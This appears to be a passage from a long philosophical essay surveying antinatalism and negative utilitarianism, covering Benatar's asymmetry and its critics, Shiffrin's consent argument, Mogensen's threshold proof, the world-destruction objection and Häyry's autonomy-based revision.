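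Because the results are so hard to believe, the premises need strong support. Benatar calls them a fundamental moral truth, and he argues that they best explain four judgements he takes to be widely accepted.

Benatar's first asymmetry is that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. He also thinks it is strange to say that you are having a child for the child's benefit, but not strange to say that you are avoiding having one because the child would suffer. Third, he holds that parents can regret having a suffering child for that child's sake, whereas nobody can regret not having a happy child for the sake of the child who was never born. Finally, he thinks we are right to be sad about people suffering in distant places, but needn't be sad about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

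### Good for whom?

Few people dispute that pain is bad and pleasure is good. Critics usually attack the claims about absence, starting with the claim that the absence of pain can be good even when there is nobody it is good for.

Elizabeth Harman, in a critical study of Benatar's book, argues that he shifts between two senses of "good": impersonally good, meaning that something makes the world better, and good for a particular person. In the impersonal sense, the absence of pain is plausibly good even if nobody exists, but the absence of pleasure then looks bad, because the world lacks something good. In the personal sense, the absence of pleasure plausibly isn't bad, since nobody misses it, but the absence of pain isn't good either, since nobody is spared it. The asymmetry therefore appears only if the claim about pain uses the impersonal sense and the claim about pleasure uses the personal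 one. *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance* (Lo Sapio 2024) attributes to McMahan the related objection that the claim about absent pain is hard to understand as a claim about anybody.

In *Still Better Never to Have Been*, a reply to Harman and several others, Benatar (2012) keeps to the personal reading. In a passage Draper quotes, he asks whether coming into existence is better or worse for the person, not whether it would make the world better. Elsewhere he explains that "good" is comparative, meaning that if Jane never exists, the absence of her pain is better than its presence would have been, judged by the interests she would have had.

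That explains how the absence of pain can be good. But Jane would also have had an interest in pleasure, and judged by that interest its absence seems worse. Benatar answers that nobody exists to be deprived of the pleasure, but equally nobody exists to be relieved of the pain. Chappell's *Against Anti-natalism* makes this point by parodying the argument: we have no reason to avoid creating miserable people, since if we don't create them, nobody will exist to benefit from our preventing their suffering. Everyone rejects that argument, and Chappell concludes that creating a happy person can benefit them just as creating a miserable one can harm them. So Benatar's reply answers the charge that he changes the subject halfway through, but it gives him no reason to treat pleasure differently from pain apart from the four judgements.

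The reply also limits what the argument can prove, because the fifth member of the group ranks worlds and Benatar says he doesn't. Someone could accept that existence harmed everyone and still think a world with a happy civilisation is better than an empty one. Draper, for one, believes there are impersonal reasons to favour a world with happy lives in it. Getting from Benatar's conclusion to the fifth member's ranking requires another premise, that a world can't be better if it is worse for everyone who lives in it. Many people would accept that premise, but it isn't one of Benatar's four claims.

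### The logic of "better"

In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) argues that Benatar's claims about pleasure contradict each other. Philosophers commonly define "good" in terms of "better" in one of two ways. On the first definition, something is good if it is better than its absence. So if pleasure is good, it is better than no pleasure, which Benatar denies for people who never exist. On the second, something is good if it is better than something indifferent. From this definition, Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa derived a theorem that whatever is good is better than whatever isn't good. Pleasure is good, and an absence of pleasure that deprives nobody isn't, so pleasure must again be better.

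In Draper's account, Benatar answers that pleasure can be absent in more than one way. When he calls pleasure good, he can mean that it is better than its absence in someone who exists but lacks it. That fits the first definition and doesn't commit him to comparing pleasure with the absence of a person. But his second premise is then weaker than it first appears, because most readers who accept that "pleasure is good" probably don't take it to mean good only by comparison with deprivation.

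Benatar makes a similar distinction in response to Brill. "Pleasure is intrinsically good" could mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He accepts only the first. To make the second look silly, he invents "shmersons", beings who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears if they existed, and asks whether it is worse that there are none. The example is funny mainly because the source of the pleasure is trivial. Fewer people would find the question absurd if the shmersons had friendships and music.

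Bradley anticipates another reply, that pleasure and its absence in the never-existing can't be compared. He finds this unmotivated, since pain and its absence supposedly can be. He also argues that if absent pleasure is comparable with absent pain, absent pain with present pain, and present pain with present pleasure, then absent pleasure is comparable with present pleasure. This second argument fails because two things can both be better than a third without being comparable to each other. His first objection is more serious, and whether anyone can answer it depends on how much the asymmetry explains.

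### Other explanations of the same judgements

Benatar's premises lose their main support if a less drastic view explains the four judgements equally well. Harman suggests that our reasons not to cause suffering are much stronger than our reasons to cause good experiences. This would explain why creating a miserable child seems so much worse than failing to create a happy one. Draper doubts that it explains enough, because we have far more reason to give an existing person decades of happy life than to create a new person who will enjoy decades of happiness. Both would be good experiences, so Harman's suggestion doesn't explain the difference.

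David Boonin gives a more elaborate explanation. He proposes that an absence of pleasure is worse if the person who would have enjoyed it would have had a life that served their interests. In his example, a Lucky Couple could have a child who would experience a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain, and it would be better for the child to exist. But he adds a separate principle that a choice is wrong, other things being equal, if there is, as a result, an actual person for whom it made things worse. Creating a miserable child is therefore wrong, because the child will exist and be worse off, while failing to create the Lucky Child isn't wrong, because there will be no such child. Together the principles imply the procreation asymmetry and allow a happy life to be a benefit.

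One of Benatar's three replies is that Boonin's first principle begs the question, because it applies only once we know whose interests existence would serve. An antinatalist can answer "nobody's" and reach the opposite result. This is true, but Boonin needs to show only that believers in the procreation asymmetry can consistently think that existence can benefit people, not that they are right.

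Benatar also asks why the principle about wrongdoing concerns people for whom a choice makes things worse. A mirror-image principle, on which it is wrong to pass up a choice that results in an actual person for whom things are better, would destroy the asymmetry. He makes a similar objection to Rivka Weinberg, who explains the asymmetry by saying that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. If we create Sad, someone's interests suffer, and if we don't create Happy, nobody's do. But it is equally true that if we create Happy somebody gains, and if we don't create Sad nobody does. Weinberg gets her asymmetry by considering only what happens when people break the supposed duties. Benatar is right that these accounts build in some preference for avoiding harm, but his own premises do too, so the objection gives us little reason to prefer his.

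Boonin's remaining reply is more damaging. His principle about wrongdoing can explain why nobody has a duty to have a happy child, but the other three judgements aren't about duties. If it would have been better for the Lucky Child to exist, his parents could sensibly have him for his sake, and they could regret for his sake that they didn't. We would also have grounds to regret that no happy people live on empty islands. Boonin therefore has to give up these three judgements and can't explain them.

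How much this weakens Benatar's argument depends on how firm the judgements are, and they seem less firm than the claim about duties. Many people do say that they want a child in order to give someone a good life. When David Spurrett made this point, Benatar replied that people unschooled in these questions also address the dead in the second person at funerals, and that the practice is no less strange for being common. He can fairly say this, but it fits poorly with an argument that relies on widely accepted judgements. Allowing a little regret for the happy people who never lived on an empty island seems easier than believing that a pinprick can make a wonderful life worse than none.

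### Accepting the premises without the conclusion

Draper accepts all four of Benatar's claims but rejects his conclusion. She traces the claims to a deeper difference between pain and pleasure. A person's pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. The standards for judging an outcome then depend on which outcome comes about.

Suppose Jane's life would contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. If she exists, both count, so her life has a value of +80, compared with zero for not existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value and only the pain counts, so existence has a value of −10. Benatar in effect uses only the standard that applies in both cases, the one about pain. Draper thinks we should rank the outcomes by each full set of standards and draw a conclusion only if the rankings agree. Here they disagree, so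 the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

If the numbers were reversed, Jane would have 10 units of pleasure and 90 of pain. Her life would be worth −80 by one set of standards and −90 by the other. It would be worse than not existing by both sets, so she shouldn't be created. The view preserves the procreation asymmetry and the common-sense belief that a very good life isn't worse than no life.

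We can apply the same method to the 100 lives. Their happiness far outweighs their misery by the standards that hold if they exist, but only the misery counts by the standards that hold if they don't. Creating them is therefore neither better nor worse than creating nobody. This avoids the antinatalist sum more cleanly than Frick's or Meacham's views do, but a group choosing between the civilisation and the empty world gets no guidance on which to prefer. Draper fills such gaps with impersonal value. She also admits that the difference between pain and pleasure on which her account rests is extremely puzzling, so Bradley could still ask why anyone should believe it. And she allows that Benatar might be right on other grounds, since he also argues that actual lives go much worse than people think.

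### Consent and imposition

Other antinatalists object to what parents do to a child rather than to how the child's life compares with never existing. Seana Shiffrin set out the best-known argument of this kind in 1999. She argues that we may break an unconscious man's arm to drag him out of a car that is about to explode, but not to give him an unusually good memory, even if he would gain more than he lost. Without someone's consent, we may harm them to prevent a greater harm but not to provide a pure benefit. A child can't consent to being created and would not have been harmed by not being created, so its parents impose the burdens of life on it solely for the sake of benefits. Meijers (2020) classes this as an argument that procreation is always wrong at least pro tanto, meaning that there is always a reason against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

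Chappell replies that paramedics treat unconscious patients without consent and expect thanks afterwards. But the paramedics are preventing a greater harm, which Shiffrin allows. Pearson comes closer to answering Shiffrin. He suspects that people undervalue the extra memory because they are biased towards the way things are. He also suggests that many of us would agree in advance to a rule allowing painful improvements while we were unconscious, and notes that societies already give children an education along with a share of the national debt. The appeal to advance agreement is his weakest reply, since a child who doesn't exist yet can't agree to the rule either.

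Häyry and Sukenick find the arguments from consent, asymmetry, risk and quality of life unconvincing as a practical case against having children, because these arguments concern possible people who may never exist. Their own argument concerns people already born, whom parents and society raise to honour their parents for giving them life and to regard having children as normal. This upbringing makes it very hard for them to choose otherwise. The objection is to this pressure rather than to birth, so a family that raised its children to think freely about the matter would seem to escape it.

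Häyry and Sukenick's argument would stand even if new lives contained no suffering, since contented people can also live under pressure they never chose. Shiffrin's consent argument relies on life imposing some harm or burden, so if pain disappeared, it would have to rest on other burdens, such as having to die. The fifth member could accept a populated world in which nobody suffered, but an antinatalist who objects simply to the lack of consent would still object to every birth in it.

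## Views on which happiness cannot outweigh suffering

Someone can reach the fifth member's ranking without any theory about creating people. They only have to believe that the happiness in a civilisation doesn't make up for the suffering in it, whether or not the people concerned exist yet. Karl Popper came close to this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain, least of all when one person has the pleasure and another the pain. He proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" in place of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

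R. N. Smart named the idea negative utilitarianism in 1958, in a short paper attacking it. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord recounts that Popper disowned it, saying he had meant a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes Ord's account of Popper's views. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without pointing readers to work that challenges them, such as the claim that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson cites Clark Wolf, who wanted population choices to aim at minimising suffering and deprivation, and Thomas Metzinger, who proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism".

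### Four views and three worlds

Ord separates four versions by how much weight they give to happiness:

- Weak negative utilitarians count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight, at some finite rate of exchange.
- Absolute negative utilitarians give happiness no value of its own.
- Lexical negative utilitarians value happiness, but think no amount of it makes up for even the slightest suffering, so it can only break ties.
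- Lexical threshold negative utilitarians think happiness can make up for minor suffering but not for suffering beyond a certain point.

Comparing three worlds shows how much these views differ. The first is empty. In the second, the pinprick world, a million people live wonderful lives and one of them once pricks her thumb. In the third, the torment world, a trillion people live wonderful lives and one other person is in agony from birth to death.

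| View | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Torment world | Pinprick world | Empty world |
| Absolute | Empty world | Pinprick world | Torment world |
| Lexical | Empty world | Pinprick world | Torment world |
| Lexical threshold | Pinprick world | Empty world | Torment world |

The weak view's ranking depends on how much more weight it gives suffering than happiness. Suppose a wonderful life is worth 100 units, the life of agony is worth minus a million, and suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness. The trillion happy lives contribute 100 trillion units and the agony subtracts a billion. If suffering counted more than 100 million times as much, the empty world would rank above the torment world, though a large enough increase in the number of happy lives would reverse the ranking. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit organisation, describes views on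 which extreme suffering is so bad that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. A large enough weight on suffering relative to happiness would have a similar effect, so in practice a weak negative utilitarian might rank worlds just as somebody with a threshold does.

Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians agree about all three worlds. They disagree about a happy world in which nobody suffers. The absolutist thinks it is exactly as good as an empty world, while the lexical negative utilitarian thinks it is better. The fifth member of the group could hold either view, since she has no objection to people who don't suffer.

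She could also believe in a threshold, if she expected any large civilisation to contain some torment. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28. If only one life in 10^27 fell below the threshold, ten people would still have such lives. But with that view, she would change her vote if somebody showed her how to prevent torment, even if every future life contained a few pinpricks.

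Some people who sound like negative utilitarians hold none of these views. They count happiness and suffering equally but believe that most lives happen to contain more suffering than happiness. They would rank the three worlds as classical utilitarians do and could argue with the other four about the facts.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Andreas Mogensen has an argument that should trouble people who have no sympathy for negative utilitarianism. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold from five assumptions that many people would accept. He doesn't endorse the conclusion, and is more interested in what it costs to avoid it. He works with whole lives, each of which has a level of lifetime welfare. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero aren't. The assumptions are these:

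1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: adding the same lives to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.
4. The torment premise: some number of tormented lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
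5. The outweighing premise: adding happy lives to a population makes it worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

If the torment premise is true, then what Tim Mulgan calls the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is false. Derek Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any large population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Mulgan's reversal is that some vast population of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of unbroken agony. Most people who consider the reversal find it very hard to believe.

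In the proof, ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ≻ means "is better than". T is a tormented life and L is a lousy one, just below zero. Suppose the torment premise holds for ten billion tormented lives. Mogensen first shows that a single tormented life must also be worse than any number of lousy ones. If it weren't, then by completeness it would be at least as good as some number of them, say a thousand:

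T ≽ 1,000L

By separability, we can add a tormented life to both sides, or a thousand lousy lives to both sides:

2T ≽ T + 1,000L

T + 1,000L ≽ 2,000L

By transitivity, 2T ≽ 2,000L. Repeating this argument shows that ten billion tormented lives are at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the torment premise. The same contradiction follows if we replace a thousand with any other number.

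Now take any population X and add any happy population Y, as large and as happy as you like. By the outweighing premise, there is some number n of lousy lives that would make the addition a change for the worse:

X ≻ X + Y + nL

But one tormented life is worse than n lousy ones, so by separability:

X + Y + nL ≻ X + Y + T

By transitivity, X ≻ X + Y + T, so it is better to add nobody than to add the happy population and one tormented life. If X is the empty world and Y is the trillion happy people, the empty world is better than the torment world.

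### Which assumption to give up

A classical utilitarian rejects the torment premise. If a tormented life is worth minus a million and a lousy one minus one, ten billion tormented lives are exactly as bad as 10^16 lousy ones, and adding one more lousy life makes the lousy lives worse in total. Giving suffering a fixed extra weight doesn't change this, because the weight multiplies both totals. Anyone who adds up welfare this way has to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, though Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they can't see why it is repugnant. A negative utilitarian who adds up suffering also has to reject the torment premise, but she doesn't need it, since any extra suffering makes a world worse on her view.

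Opponents of the outweighing premise think some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. Lexical total utilitarianism gives each life a pair of numbers, one for deep things such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. We add the numbers separately and compare the deep totals first. If a very good life is (1, 0) and a slightly bad one is (0, −1), then one very good life and a trillion slightly bad ones come to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which is better than the empty world's (0, 0). On this theory, a tormented life has a negative deep number, and enough very good lives can outweigh it.

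Mogensen thinks the outweighing premise could settle whether the world is good overall. Roughly 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time, and many wild animals produce enormous numbers of young that soon die. If most of these animals have lives slightly worse than neutral, the premise implies that together they might easily outweigh all human happiness. Someone who rejects the premise can reply that no number of such lives outweighs the best human lives.

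Rejecting any of the other three assumptions helps less. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned transitivity, but Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving it up. People who judge populations by average welfare reject separability. Parfit objects that ancient Egyptians' welfare would then affect whether we should have children today, so we would have to consult Egyptologists before deciding.

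Draper, who thinks a good life is neither better nor worse than no life, would presumably reject completeness. Rejecting it blocks only the step from many tormented lives to one. The rest of the proof shows that some number of tormented lives outweighs any amount of happiness. If that number is ten billion, a future of 10^28 people would reach it with one tormented life in every 10^18. Mogensen also shows that, even without completeness, adding a happy civilisation along with one tormented life can never be at least as good as adding nobody. So someone who rejects completeness need not say that the empty world is better than the torment world, but can't say that the empty world is worse.

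This leaves the torment and outweighing premises. They might gain some support if the conclusion were plausible in itself, and some people think Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" shows that it is. Omelas is a blissful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room. Mogensen suspects that readers recoil because the citizens are using the child. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and has no connection to Omelas, except that rescuing the child would destroy the city's happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the child's suffering should decide the matter. Jamie Mayerfeld discusses a similar case, but says his own intuition survives this kind of change.

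The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's misery, although horrific, is far from the worst that can happen to somebody, so someone who believes in a threshold might set it lower. It adds that destroying a city involves other evils and that people tend to favour whatever already exists, so a fairer test would ask whether to create the city and the suffering child together, starting from nothing. That test does seem fairer, and it makes the case much closer to the choice between the empty world and the torment world.

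### Small steps from a pinprick to agony

The most common objection to thresholds is the sequence argument. Ord imagines a long series of pains, from extreme agony to a pinprick, each barely different from the next. A million people in agony must be only finitely many times as bad as a million people in very slightly less pain, and so on down the series. A million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one, and a happy year makes up for one pinprick. Multiplying these finite ratios together gives a finite amount of happiness that makes up for a million people in agony.

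To resist the argument, someone who believes in a threshold must claim that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain makes things infinitely worse, that one extra pinprick does, or that there is some small amount of value that no extra happiness could ever add. Ord finds all three claims unintuitive, but he can imagine someone accepting one of them.

The sequence argument proves less than it seems to, because a finite number can be very large. If the series has a thousand steps and each makes the pain twice as bad, agony is 2^1,000 (about 10^301) times as bad as a pinprick. The known universe could not hold that many happy years. So the argument might refute the threshold in theory and still leave the empty world better than every real alternative.

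The sequence argument also bears on Mogensen's proof, since the torment premise puts the same kind of barrier between tormented lives and slightly bad ones. Mogensen sets aside general objections to such barriers while considering his conclusion, because one of his premises relies on a barrier of this kind. A reader who finds the sequence argument convincing therefore has a reason to reject the torment premise and accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

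*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding 2022) collects several replies from defenders of thresholds. Justin Klocksiem accepts a sharp line between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding compares this to the line between feeling neutral and feeling slightly bad, which are also very close. No number of neutral moments is worse than one slightly unpleasant moment, and nobody finds this odd. The comparison is imperfect because neutral moments aren't bad, whereas discomfort is. Vinding suggests that genuine pain might involve a new kind of badness, perhaps from a different brain circuit, that also starts from nothing. But then the faintest trace of that new badness would be worse than any amount of discomfort, which is hard to believe of a pain that has only just become genuine.

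Another reply is that each additional mild pain adds less badness than the one before. If the first adds 1 unit, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a torture with 3 units of badness is worse than any number of mild pains. But then the millionth person's headache hardly matters, though it hurts just as much as the first person's. Vinding mentions a version on which mild pains add up normally when we compare them with each other and lose weight only when we compare them with worse pains.

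Vinding himself prefers to treat "infinitely worse" as a matter of degree. He describes a series of a hundred steps in which it is 0.01 true that each pain is infinitely worse than the next. If the degrees add up, it is 0.05 true across five steps and completely true across all hundred, with no sudden jump. In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) examined whether the sequence argument stays valid in logics that allow for degrees of truth. The answer depends on how we translate transitivity into those logics. The argument is valid on several strong versions of transitivity but not on weaker ones. Knutsson tentatively finds nearly all the versions that make it valid problematic, but says a few moderately strong ones might be acceptable.

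So the sequence argument isn't a refutation. But someone choosing between a world with a lot of moderate pain and one with a little severe pain still has to pick one, even if it is only half true that the severe pain is infinitely worse.

None of these replies locates the threshold, but the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses a view that places it where suffering becomes so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. This at least ties the threshold to something that matters to the sufferer. Ord also suspects that people feel no difference between a million sufferers and a billion, and so shouldn't trust their intuitions about large numbers. The Center replies that someone who thinks no amount of ugly art could be as bad as extreme suffering may understand the numbers and think that the two are different kinds of thing.

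### Doing without positive value

Threshold views all let happiness count for something, so they have to explain where it stops counting. A simpler view is that happiness never counts. Teo Ajantaival, who works for the Center for Reducing Suffering, calls theories of this kind minimalist axiologies. An axiology is a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, and a minimalist one has the form "the less this, the better". Ajantaival (2024) traces such views to Buddhist and Epicurean philosophy. Their holders disagree about what there should be less of, such as suffering, frustrated preferences or some longer list of bad things, but they agree that nothing is good in a way that could by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere.

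Ajantaival thinks other philosophers rarely defend their assumption that enough good things can always offset bad ones. He imagines a life that alternates between unbearable agony and bliss. If enough bliss can always offset agony, this life can contain more well-being than a completely untroubled one, however long the agony lasts. A minimalist would choose the untroubled life, and many other people probably would as well.

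Knutsson gives a more personal reason, saying that when he examines his own experiences carefully, he can't find any that he would call positive. At supposed high points, such as major accomplishments, he has mainly felt relief, sometimes mixed with excitement about what to do next. If he called a visit to a spa pleasant, he would mean that it involved less discomfort than usual. He doesn't insist that people who report positive experiences are mistaken, and attributes the disagreement to how people choose to label their experiences. This modest position gives people who believe they have positive experiences little reason to change their minds.

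Ord's objection to absolute negative utilitarianism applies here. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly everything that makes them happy. Afterwards they will have only muzak and potatoes, but they won't suffer. An absolute negative utilitarian who alone could prevent the change would have no reason to do so, which Ord calls devastatingly callous. Knutsson can answer that there was no positive well-being to lose. He also argues that in real life people with more of what we call well-being tend to suffer less, so a negative utilitarian would usually want to protect it. That is probably true, but in Ord's example there is no suffering either way. Some minimalists who care about frustrated preferences could say that the inhabitants would be worse off because they would want their old lives back. Ord could avoid this reply by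 supposing that they forget those lives.

Minimalists can still think that lives have value. Ajantaival argues that friendship, knowledge, health and much else have great value because of what they prevent. A doctor may spare thousands of people pain, and even a quiet pleasure can restore someone's strength to help others. A minimalist can therefore save a drowning stranger, enjoy a holiday and be glad that hospitals exist. Minimalists who count frustrated preferences or ruined projects as bad can add that an early death is bad for the person who dies.

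However, this kind of value disappears when we compare complete worlds. The doctor matters because there are patients, and an empty world has neither. The total suffering in the torment world already reflects everything its inhabitants did to reduce it. A minimalist therefore still ranks the empty world above the pinprick world, unless the people in the pinprick world can reduce suffering outside it.

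### Trades that people make for themselves

Ord's main argument against every version of negative utilitarianism starts from ordinary trade-offs, such as sprinting for a bus to get to the theatre on time or staying hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, a negative utilitarian has to call the trade bad and prevent it, although it makes every person better off. The result is more extreme for lexical negative utilitarians. In Ord's example, someone in utopia pricks her thumb while smelling a rose and thinks the scent well worth the pain. To prevent that pain, a lexical negative utilitarian would reduce everyone, including her, to a drab life of muzak and potatoes.

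Weak negative utilitarians might say that suffering simply matters more than happiness, so 5 units of suffering can outweigh 10 of happiness. Ord asks what these units measure. If they measure moral importance, a unit of each is equally important by definition, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. If they measure how much something contributes to a person's well-being, the view opposes trade-offs that are good for everyone. He sees no third scale on which suffering could count for more.

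A minimalist will answer that the hungry filmgoer is trading one discomfort for another, perhaps hunger now for disappointment later. This explanation fits some cases better than others. Someone who sets the threshold at the point where consent becomes impossible can allow the film and the rose, since people willingly put up with the discomfort in both cases. But a person might agree beforehand to an hour of agony in return for decades of happiness, lose the ability to consent during that hour, and be glad afterwards that they agreed. The threshold view would still imply that no amount of happiness made up for the hour.

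The argument doesn't affect the threshold in Mogensen's proof, because he compares whole lives. Each person's happiness can offset their own suffering in whatever way is best for them, and an hour of agony in a wonderful life doesn't make it a tormented life. He concludes that one person's happiness can't make up for somebody else's life of torment, which is close to what Popper wrote. Ord's examples of people making sacrifices for their own benefit aren't evidence against that, since the tormented person in the torment world gets nothing in return.

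Ord also has a rival explanation for why suffering seems so urgent. Perhaps we want to help whoever is worst off, and they are usually the ones who are suffering. His test is a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person isn't giving suffering strict priority. The test works well against views that give even minor pains lexical priority, but someone who gives priority only to suffering above a threshold can also choose to help the wretched person, since the fortunate person's suffering is minor.

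### The world-destruction objection

Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian who could destroy the world painlessly would have a duty to do it. Ingemar Hedenius had published much the same argument against his own theory, in Swedish, three years earlier. This has been the standard objection to negative utilitarianism ever since, and many people consider it decisive.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that the argument gives nobody a reason to choose classical utilitarianism over negative utilitarianism, although the people who use it often do. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. According to classical utilitarianism, this would be right even if everyone on Earth were already living in a paradise without any suffering. Knutsson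 doesn't claim that a negative utilitarian can escape the world destruction argument.

In some cases, classical utilitarianism requires killing a population and replacing it, while negative utilitarianism does not. Suppose the existing population would have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and the replacements would have 200 and 50. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 80 to 150, so classical utilitarianism requires the killing. Negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering would rise from 20 to 50.

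Knutsson goes further and finds the killings that classical utilitarianism would require harder to accept than those negative utilitarianism would require. We often excuse killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but hardly anyone would excuse killing to make room for happier people. This argument is persuasive while the world contains horrors, but less so in a paradise where the only suffering is mild and brief. Absolute negative utilitarianism requires killing everyone there too, even though nobody thinks sparing a person a headache justifies killing them.

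In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) agrees that many well-known counterexamples to the view have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, so he looks for new ones that don't. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that classical utilitarianism also faces counterparts to his new cases, and worse ones. This dispute matters mainly to people who already accept some form of utilitarianism. Those who think killing innocent people is wrong regardless of its effect on the total can use such counterexamples against both theories.

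They can also keep a suffering-focused ranking of worlds. Smart's objection relies on the rule that we must bring about the best outcome, and a person can think the empty world is best without accepting that rule. Mogensen's conclusion also only ranks populations, and he notes that we might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking. Still, he considers the conclusion's apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback.

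The Center for Reducing Suffering's comments on his paper dispute this implication. Somebody who believes in a threshold may also think that being killed, or having one's rights violated, is about as bad as a life of torment. Killing everyone would then be terrible, whereas extinction through a free choice not to have children might not be bad at all. But this reply is weaker if the future would be very large. Killing everyone now would kill about eight billion people, whereas if one in a billion of 10^28 future people had a life of torment, there would be 10^19 such lives, more than a billion for every person killed. The comments also suggest that humanity may soon abolish suffering, or might prevent more of it than it causes, for instance among wild animals. For someone who accepts the threshold and these numbers, the case for humanity's survival depends mostly on these possibilities.

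### Häyry's revision

Häyry accepts that Smart's objection is a serious problem for theories concerned only with suffering, and has tried to build a negative utilitarianism that avoids it. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) still gives happiness no weight, but starts from two basic needs: the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life, which he calls autonomy. He considers it equally bad to frustrate either need. Since most people want to go on living, killing them frustrates their need for autonomy even if it is painless.

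Häyry turns these needs into duties through a series of questions. If people accept the thing that frustrates their needs, nobody else has a duty to do anything about it. If they don't accept it but can avoid it themselves, it is sensible for them to do so, but no duty arises. If they can't avoid it, others have a provisional duty to help. If helping would frustrate someone else's basic needs, Häyry defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the frustrations on each side. That inquiry may draw on any reasonable moral view.

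Applying this to extinction, he concludes that humanity's survival will continue to cause suffering but that humankind can choose to accept it, so there is no duty to end the species. If everyone freely agreed to go extinct, that would be rational, but still not a duty. In his view, anyone who disagrees with humanity's survival may end their own life but not the lives of people who want to continue. He wouldn't kill off animals either, because they try to stay alive and he thinks it safest to treat this as an instinctive form of autonomy.

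Häyry is less permissive about having children. Would-be parents may want a child very much, but the child would suffer and would have had no say. He thinks this creates a strong provisional duty not to have children, but he defers the final judgement because the parents' needs conflict with the child's.

These two verdicts don't fit together well. On extinction, Häyry treats humankind as one agent that can accept suffering on everyone's behalf. But humanity can survive for long only if people keep having children, and he counts those children's suffering against their parents. The children haven't accepted any suffering, and neither has a dissenter like the fifth member. By his own rules this is a conflict of needs, so he should defer the question of extinction as well, rather than find that no duty arises. Deferring it would still avoid an automatic duty to press the Big Red Button.

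Häyry's revision also changes what people may do more than it changes which world is best. Nobody in an empty world has a frustrated need, so the fifth member could adopt his theory and keep her ranking of the three worlds. But she would have to give up any claim to impose the empty world on the other four. They couldn't use the theory to dismiss her, because under it their disagreement about future children would go to an inquiry in which hers counts as one of the reasonable views.

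## Whether the view would survive reflection

Many people have wished on a bad day that the world would stop. A procedure that combines considered values can leave out nearly all of these wishes, because they pass. The fifth member's wish has lasted through years of thought, but that thought was subject to the usual human gaps in knowledge and changes of mood. Whether her ranking would survive better reflection depends partly on what counts as better, which philosophers disagree about.

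### What reflection could mean

The most familiar account of reflection is reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and, where they conflict, revises whichever she is less sure of until they all fit together.

Mogensen's proof shows that this method can lead people to opposite conclusions. His five assumptions conflict with the belief that a happy civilisation containing one tormented person is better than no civilisation. Someone who is surest that enough torment outweighs any number of slightly bad lives may give up that belief and rank the empty world higher, while someone who is surest that the civilisation is better will give up one of the assumptions. Both end up with consistent views, and the method gives no further reason to reject either.

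Another account appeals to an idealised adviser. Dale Dorsey describes theories on which my good depends on what I would desire with full information or full experience, rather than what I desire now. He thinks both critics and defenders of these theories have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve.

"Full experience" is a lot to ask for a judgement about suffering. The fifth member's adviser would have to know first-hand what both a life of torment and the happiest lives are like. Her judgement might depend on which she lived through last. If she remembered everything with equal vividness, she would no longer have anything like a human mind, and the fifth member might wonder why she should defer to her. If the adviser reported that a world full of agony was beautiful in a way no human could grasp, the fifth member would probably conclude that something had gone wrong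 with the adviser.

A procedure could instead simulate her growing wiser over centuries, in good company and with time to change her mind, but the result may depend on the order of her experiences. Suppose one simulated copy works in a burns unit for a hundred years and then raises children for a hundred years, while another does the same things in the opposite order. They end up with the same information but may still disagree about the empty world. Asking each copy whether she took a good route doesn't help much, because each will tend to approve of the route that led to her present opinions, as a brainwashed copy would.

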